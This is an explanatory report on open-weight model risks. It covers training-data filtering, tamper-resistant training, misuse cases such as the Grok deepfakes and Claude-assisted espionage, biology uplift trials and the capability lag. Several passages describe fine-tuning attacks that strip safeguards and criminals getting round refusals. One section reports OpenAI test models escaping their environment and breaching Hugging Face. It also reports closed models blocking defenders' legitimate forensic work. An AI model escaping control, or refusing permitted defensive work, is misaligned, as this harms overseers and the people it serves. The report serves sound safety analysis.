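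Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. A small language model then classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was about 8% of all documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

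O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. To avoid working with real weapons information, they tested the models on related but harmless biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the version of the test that was hardest to answer without the relevant knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense.

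The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly broke the other safeguards in the study.

In absolute terms, the protection is still modest. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable data could undo it for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps was not very much, but argued that getting the data would be the main obstacle. The public datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and data on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. Their argument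 is plausible, since someone who knew enough to assemble that data would also need the model's help less. But nobody had measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

### When someone supplies the missing information

Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information that a user gave them. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. An AI agent with a search tool could find such a text itself.

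O'Brien and colleagues replied that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little. That is true for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, which a model can read and combine much faster than a person. But human experts search more effectively than novices, and a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may likewise search less effectively than one that has it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without that knowledge, but with web search, does as well on complex tasks as one that already has that knowledge.

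A second safeguard, circuit breaking, partly filled this gap. This extra training disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, and it stopped models from using the supplied information. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. The team also trained models on false biology, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone.

Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no particular facts to be abusive or attempt a harmful request, whereas its knowledge of virology comes from a small share of the training documents.

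Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. Important facts tend to appear in many documents, so a model can probably still learn them from half the documents.

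### Tests of filtering in 2026

Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford tested a more precise filter that removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest models had 1.8 billion weights. At that size, training on unfiltered data could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30. They could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, which eased a worry that a model has to know a subject to decline requests about it.

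*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that repeatedly made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. In a model with about a billion weights, restoring the lost medical knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone, but that was still only 2.1 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train the model.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, which someone could misuse to design more dangerous viruses. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but barely affected their work on other proteins. However, restoring the largest model's basic ability to handle viral sequences cost at most about $80 in computing.

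The protein result also weakens the argument that attackers will struggle to find data, because the removed sequences came from a public database and anyone could use them for fine-tuning. Developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had relied on this kind of filtering. Filtering out public sequences probably offers much less protection than filtering out laboratory know-how that few people have written down.

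*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) directly challenged *Deep Ignorance* by attacking its original 6.9-billion-weight models again. An extra step that took little compute raised the filtered model's score on the questions used in the attack from 58.5% to 69.3%, level with the unfiltered model's 68.9%. A similar step made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its data. The paper also proves mathematically that a model can hold no information about a task and still learn it in a single step.

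Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own, but their experiments don't quite establish that. On questions the models had not seen during the attack, the filtered model improved from 45% to 54% but remained behind the unfiltered model's 60%. They ran each attack only three times and stopped after 293 steps, far short of the original 10,000. Still, the result shows that developers can't infer how long a safeguard will last just from the data they left out of training.

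### Whether filtering works on frontier models

None of these follow-up studies used a model larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. The trend with size is encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford, as well as Maiwald and colleagues, found that the gap in the unwanted ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. Maiwald and colleagues also found that restoring the ability took more resources in larger models.

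But larger models may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses, or infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as unanswered questions. Finding out is expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data filtering as a powerful method, but also mentions its cost, errors and slow feedback.

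Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than dangerous knowledge of biology. Most people who use a language model never need to know how to handle a dangerous virus, so a developer can remove that subject without losing many customers. But the ability to find flaws in software comes largely from understanding software, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Defenders also need to find flaws before they can fix them. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited coding as a case where limits on dangerous abilities can conflict with a developer's commercial aims.

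A developer could still filter narrower material, such as working attack code, out of the training data. No published test shows that this would stop a model with strong programming skills from writing such code itself, and Casper and colleagues treat the question as open. Filtering therefore helps least with cyberattacks, the danger that led developers to withhold or delay models in 2026.

The technique also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment methods, points out that the same filters can erase historical events or viewpoints. Someone who alters a widely used public dataset could even affect other developers' models without their knowledge. Developers therefore have a reason to publish what their filters remove. A detailed list of hazardous documents would help attackers, so it would be safer to describe the subjects and give the number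 of documents removed.

### Training models to resist tampering

Retraining a frontier model from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model. Researchers have tried two related methods. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard last, often by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusting the weights to make the attack less effective.

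In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented such a method, TAR, as the first to withstand the range of attacks its inventors considered. Before the end of the year, other researchers warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* against relying too heavily on claims like this. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison because outside tests had found it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency.

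These defences have done much worse in outside tests than their inventors claimed. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial fine-tuning examples. When other teams tested the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. Each step can include several examples, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Like refusal training, unlearning has often failed because it leaves enough of the knowledge in the weights for a little fine-tuning to recover it.

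In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such comparisons fair. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective version of each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and convincing answer, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

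TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model's general-knowledge score was only 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format. Most of the other defences made almost no difference against a full-strength attack. These tests covered refusals rather than data filtering. They mostly used models with no more than 8 billion weights, though a few trials with larger models gave similar results.

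Some defences did better against a weaker attack. One defence, which Hossain and colleagues had tuned for that attack, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This helps explain the inflated claims. Several developers had designed and tested their defences against limited attackers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying different attacks until one works.

Attackers may not need to fine-tune these models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. Simpler, well-known attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test. The defences made it harder to teach the models harmful behaviour, but the models already had much of the relevant knowledge.

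### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five areas:

| Area | Main unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Learning which harms filtering can prevent; filtering accurately across languages, images and very large models; predicting which abilities emerge from harmless data |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Making safeguards last without damaging useful abilities; changing what a model believes without side effects; stopping it from using harmful information it finds |
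| Tampering tests | Agreeing on which attacks to include; finding the strongest ones at reasonable cost; testing the thousands of modified models in circulation |
| Staged deployment | Giving users part of a model without letting them reconstruct the rest; making such arrangements fast and cheap enough |
| Tracing models | Identifying a model after others have modified it; proving how a developer trained it |

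Better tampering tests would help soonest, because developers can't improve safeguards without knowing which ones fail. Developers can also start testing before a lasting safeguard exists, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Staged deployment would give developers options between an API and a public download. A company could run some of a model's layers on its own servers and let users run the rest, but attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and the constant exchange of data would slow the model down. A company could also publish a model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but frontier models have thousands of times more.

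Tracing could help investigators identify the model used in an attack and help hosting sites recognise modified copies of a banned model, though it does not prevent tampering. Some methods put an identifying mark in the weights, and others compare two models statistically to see whether one descends from the other. Researchers still struggle to make marks that are both hard to notice and hard to remove.

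### What a developer can claim about a safeguard

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer therefore can't responsibly say that an open-weight model is safe because it refuses harmful requests, or that nobody can restore the knowledge its filters removed. The developer can report what resources a particular attack required and how well the attack worked.

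Such a claim means little unless the developer describes the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers state the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. A safeguard that defeats a novice with a few hours to spare may not delay a well-funded group. Describing the attacker in advance also makes it harder for a company to choose a weak one after seeing the results.

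Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The developer should have outsiders repeat the attacks, because many defences have failed when someone other than their inventor tested them. It should also publish what the model can do with its refusals and outside filters removed, and base the release decision on that result.

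The developer of a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* could honestly claim only that it had removed most text on certain subjects, that the model showed little knowledge of them in tests, and that the cheapest known way to restore that knowledge costs less than $100 in computing, plus the cost of obtaining the data. It would have to add that the model can still use dangerous information a user supplies, and that a better attack may appear after release. Such a safeguard can still stop casual misusers and prevent accidents. But if the restored model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a safeguard that can be removed so cheaply would not justify publishing the weights.

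## The record of misuse up to 2026, for open and closed models

The record of harm is mixed between open and closed models, even though anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few dollars. Offenders who make sexual images of children prefer models they can download, but the largest known surge of sexual deepfakes came from a closed service. Most documented hacking cases also involve closed models, partly because the companies hosting them were monitoring use. No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so the evidence on biology comes from experiments.

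### Downloadable models and sexual images

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes the worst of this material. The foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to have it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). AI-generated material is still a small share of what the foundation handles. The true total is higher, because offenders also trade in encrypted and offline channels that the foundation's analysts cannot see.

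The analysts call open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders. The models run offline, no host filters the requests, and users can fine-tune them. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. They base their judgement about open-source systems on what offenders say and share. They often can't trace an image to a model, because people can strip the identifying data from the file.

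Offenders also warned one another against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, since the host might keep records that led back to them. Some forums banned members who tried to use such services. This is good evidence that a host's ability to monitor users deters people, but these offenders could turn to open models instead. Nobody knows how many would have given up if no developer had published a capable image model. Offenders would at least have found it harder to make images of a particular child, because a company would have had to accept the training pictures.

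For images of adults, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted variants of open image models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Most are small add-on files. The hosting site Civitai had 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

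These figures don't measure how many sexual images people made. One download could lead to thousands of images or none, and not every fake picture of a celebrity is sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a variant was for. Hawkins and colleagues thought a count of the images would probably never be available, because people make them on their own machines.

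Hosting sites still have some influence. One user had uploaded 975 of the variants, so banning a few people could have slowed the supply. Civitai had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models built to make child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there designed to make realistic images of minors. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people altogether, under pressure from payment companies.

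The trade continued elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found 156 add-on files targeting 141 female celebrities on the message board 4chan between June and November 2025. Civitai had hosted far more, although the study could count only what people shared in public. It also found links on Reddit to 54 commercial "nudifying" apps, which people can use without knowing how to run a model. Some of these apps may use open models, but their customers never handle the weights.

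### The Grok case

Grok is a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X that replies to users, and in December 2025 xAI let people ask it to edit photographs. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

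Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated for the New York Times that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, put the total number of sexualised images at about 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Its broad definition included people in swimwear, and it extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Even the lower estimate far exceeds the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work than an edited photograph.

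Because xAI had kept the weights, it could restrict the service. On 8 January X limited image generation through the public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Fortune (2026) noted that X could, in theory, identify paying users more easily. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The public account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

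The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. A week later, Euronews (2026) reported that the non-profit AI Forensics could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. Nine reporters also tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) after X announced its curbs. Grok sometimes produced such images even when the reporters said that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Reuters added that Grok's public account was no longer producing them in the same large numbers as before.

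Some abuse continued there too. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled the public account's conversations from 19 February to 27 March. They examined about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image and confirmed that in 1,526 of them, or 3%, a user asked for and received a sexual image of a real person. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person shown. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks. About 23% of the targets seemed to be private individuals, but the software that sorted them got this category right only about half the time.

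Just 839 users made these requests, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could have suspended those nine accounts. The developer of a downloaded model would not have known such users existed.

X did not always use the control it had. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on the site, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and some images remained available by direct link after X had removed the posts. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. Reporting the images as non-consensual led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removals.

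Withholding the weights let xAI cut the volume of abusive images within days, but the company had launched the feature with weak limits, acted after an outcry and left other ways to make them. Grok is a poor guide to closed image models, many of which had stricter filters. Much of the damage came from building the tool into a social network, where a single reply could make an image and publish it. Publishing the weights would not have changed that harm, but abusers could then have continued elsewhere after the restrictions.

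### Hacking and espionage

The second *International AI Safety Report* found growing evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, and cited the AI companies' own security analyses. These are some of the best-documented cases from 2025 and early 2026:

| Case | Model | What the model contributed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, reported August 2025 | Claude (closed) | Help with break-ins at 17 or more organisations, choosing data to steal, setting ransoms and writing the demands | Anthropic found the activity and closed the accounts, after the thefts |
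| Espionage that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group, September 2025 | Claude (closed) | An estimated 80–90% of the work against about 30 targets, a few of which the group breached | Anthropic noticed, banned accounts over about ten days and alerted victims |
| Spying in Ukraine linked to Russian military intelligence, July 2025 | A Qwen model (open-weight, on a hosted service) | Simple commands for collecting information and documents | Ukraine's computer emergency team found the malicious software |
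| Ransomware prototype, August 2025 | gpt-oss (open-weight) | Malicious code written while the program ran | The security company ESET found it; it turned out to be a university research project |
| Break-ins to more than 600 firewalls, early 2026 | Commercial AI services, reportedly including Claude and DeepSeek | Planning and programming for an attacker of limited skill | Amazon's security staff found files on the attacker's exposed server |

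In the first two cases, Anthropic could close accounts and warn other people, but it acted too late for the extortion victims. Anthropic's own account of large-scale distillation also suggests that monitoring doesn't catch everything quickly. A banned attacker can open another account or switch to an open model, so a ban achieves less as open models get better.

How much the attackers gained is harder to judge. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but a state group with skilled hackers might have succeeded without it, though more slowly or against fewer targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers mostly used its models to speed up familiar methods. Google had reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in January 2025.

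All three companies have an interest in presenting misuse as limited and under control. They also decide which cases to publish. When Anthropic described the espionage campaign, some security researchers complained that it had given too little technical detail for anyone else to check its account.

The two open-weight cases are less significant. A competent programmer could have written the commands that the Qwen model supplied. The Russian software also sent its requests to a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face, whose host could have cut off access. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, nobody could have cut them off.

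By mid-2026, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 had given criminals a much stronger open model to try. People on Russian-language hacking forums discussed how easily they could get round its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Criminals who had been buying purpose-built chatbots or stolen access to closed models could now run their own model. Axios' sources mostly worked for security companies, which benefit when customers are worried. But one of them, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, said much of the AI-written malware found so far was not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to expand their attacks with AI as much as they wanted.

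### GLM-5.2 in the hands of defenders

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with help from GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's staff had first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff said this was because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to The Stack, the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's activity.

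This is a documented case of open weights helping a defender when closed models would not. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called that overstated. In remarks reported by The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he said a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

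Delangue's company depends on open models and has far more technical expertise than most hospitals, so its success is weak evidence of how other victims would fare. Closed developers could remove much of open models' advantage by giving verified security teams versions that refuse less. But a team would have to arrange access before an attack, and it might not want to send records of a break-in to another company.

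The breach also shows how hard it is to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had reconstructed thousands of the intruder's actions but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. If someone had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, there would have been no provider to identify it.

### Why closed models fill the record

A case of misuse enters the record only if somebody notices it, connects it to a particular model and publishes the finding:

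> recorded cases = actual cases × share that someone traces to a model × share of those that someone publishes

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals misuse closed models 1,000 times and open models 1,000 times. Closed providers trace 10% of their cases, investigators trace 1% of the open ones, and half of the traced cases in each group become public. The public record would then contain 50 closed cases and 5 open ones, even though misuse was equally common. If it contained 20 open cases instead of 5, at the same rates of tracing and publication, open models would have been misused four times as often as closed ones.

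Nobody knows how misuse divides between open and closed models. A closed provider can count only the misuse it catches, and usually nobody can count the misuse of a model running on someone's own computer. Closed services also have far more users than any open model, so they would produce more cases even if users of both were equally likely to cause harm.

The bias varies with the type of harm. Outsiders could count the images Grok's account posted in public without xAI's help, but not those people made privately in the app. Images made with open models become visible mainly when someone shares them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on 4chan, argues that earlier research overlooked pictures of ordinary people because these are scattered, circulate less and attract little attention. Scam emails and malicious code may carry no sign of AI use.

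The small number of known hacking cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe. But that does not justify assuming a huge number of hidden cases. Companies that respond to break-ins see the results of an attack whichever model the attacker used, so they would probably notice a large rise in successful attacks even if nobody could identify the models involved. Baker's account suggests that AI had not yet transformed most of what these companies were seeing in mid-2026.

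### What the biology trials found

No public report describes anyone making a biological weapon with an AI model's help, so researchers have relied on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with such a task. Two early ones appeared in January 2024. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had small teams spend seven weeks planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference between the two groups.

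OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet, using 50 biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

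Models then improved at this kind of task. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The trial was small, was done for Anthropic, and, like the two from 2024, tested planning rather than laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless virus in five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received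 safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group came closest to a clear benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though the AI group reached the goal about six days sooner. People with AI models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

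The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices had trouble recognising the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

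The trial was too small to settle the question. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

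Other features of the design could make the result misleading in either direction. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than a real project would be. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the three companies that made the models, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

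All the models were closed, but the companies had switched off the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial is a rough test of what novices could do with an open-weight model of mid-2025 ability. The results suggest that publishing such a model would not have made laboratory work dramatically easier for them, though it might have helped somewhat. The trial did not measure how much a trained biologist would gain or what a newer model would add.

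Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Together, the two results suggest that by 2025 AI could give novices much of the knowledge they lacked, but not the practical skill. So even if a model passes a written virology test, that isn't enough to show that it would let a novice make a virus.

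### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of open and closed models would start with a representative sample of attacks or abuse images. Investigators would examine the devices involved to establish which models, if any, the offenders had used. They would compare models of similar ability over the same period, count misuse per user as well as in total, and record how serious each case was. They would also have to estimate what the offenders would have done if nobody had published the weights, since some would have switched to a closed model or an older tool.

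No published study appears to have done this. Police recover devices in only some cases, and companies rarely share records of the users they ban. An attacker may use several models at once, as in the firewall break-ins. There are no known cases to sample for biological weapons.

Release dates offer a partial substitute. If one kind of harm rises after a capable open model appears, while similar harms that the model could not assist stay level, the release probably contributed. Hawkins and colleagues came close to such a test. They found that uploads of new deepfake model variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month the open image model Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. But they counted tools rather than images or victims, and had no comparison group to separate the effect of Flux from Civitai's general growth.

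In biology, researchers could run a trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with an equally capable open model with its safeguards removed. The difference between the second and third groups would measure how much protection closed access gives against novices. If 6.6% of people succeeded with the closed model, the same share as with the internet alone in the 2025 trial, the researchers would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with the open model, about four times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had. Their trial took eight weeks, and they published the results six months later, by which time all three companies had released newer models.

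## 2024 to 2026: how far open models trail closed ones

So far, withholding a model's weights has delayed the spread of its abilities rather than prevented it, because another developer has later published a model about as capable. As with GPT-2, the benefit depends on what defenders do before an open-weight model catches up. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted partners in April 2026. Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by the time Z.ai released a comparable model, within about five months.

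Estimates of the capability lag run from about two months to ten. Much of that spread comes from how people measure it.

### Matching scores on the same tests

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a public index of test results. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model at that time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

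Open models' lag on release day and their lag today are different quantities, though people often compare one with the other. Suppose open developers publish a new best model every three months, and each is two months behind when it comes out. The current lag then grows from two months to five between releases and averages three and a half, but someone who measures only on release days will report two.

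The lag on the day an open-weight model is released is the shortest time defenders have had to prepare for any of its abilities that are new to open models. Closed models gained some of those abilities earlier, so defenders had longer to prepare for them.

Raschka's figures for how far open models trailed closed ones on release day show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026 the gap was 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

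### Putting different tests on one scale

Matching scores works only if both models took the same tests, and tests stop separating models as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark suits only a particular era, so no single set of benchmarks can track the gap over several years. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, all five models in the main comparison scored between 95% and 100% on each of three mathematics tests. Those tests could no longer separate the models, but a test hard enough to do so would have been too hard for most models of 2024.

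Item response theory gets round this problem. Psychologists developed it for exams, to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. CAISI uses the simplest version, which gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds depend only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, so a stronger model's lead multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets the scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds, as in chess ratings. If one model solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 2.5, or a 71% chance of solving the task.

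The next example uses invented figures and assumes that all tasks within a test are equally hard.

| Model | Older test | Newer test | Points above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the oldest | 50% | Not taken (2% predicted) | 0 |
| B | 91% | 20% | 400 |
| C, the newest | Not taken (99% predicted) | 71% | 800 |

B has ten times A's odds on the older test, and C has ten times B's odds on the newer one. C is therefore 800 points ahead of A, even though they were never given the same test. With enough models like B that link one test to another, an analyst can put models from different years on one scale and find when a closed model first reached a given open model's score. CAISI's overall scale links 35 models through 15 benchmarks.

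The weakness of using one number for a model's ability is that a model can be near the frontier in programming and well behind it in science. CAISI therefore estimates hacking ability on a separate scale. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on that scale, and one released six months earlier on the overall scale.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published the longest series of estimates. It uses its own index, which also combines many benchmarks through item response theory.

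| Published | Abilities measured | Period covered | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average (7 points) |
| May 2026 | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points) |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | Models available at the time | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking | Models available at the time | 6 to 7 months |

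Only the first two rows of the table measure general ability, and Epoch AI called the change between them slight, so the table does not show the gap doubling within a year. The lag on the furniture test, reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is in a subject where closed models had recently improved from 28% to 80% in ten months.

The May figure also depends on a lenient rule. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it randomly resampled its test results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

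Some such allowance is reasonable because the scores are imprecise. Epoch's best estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

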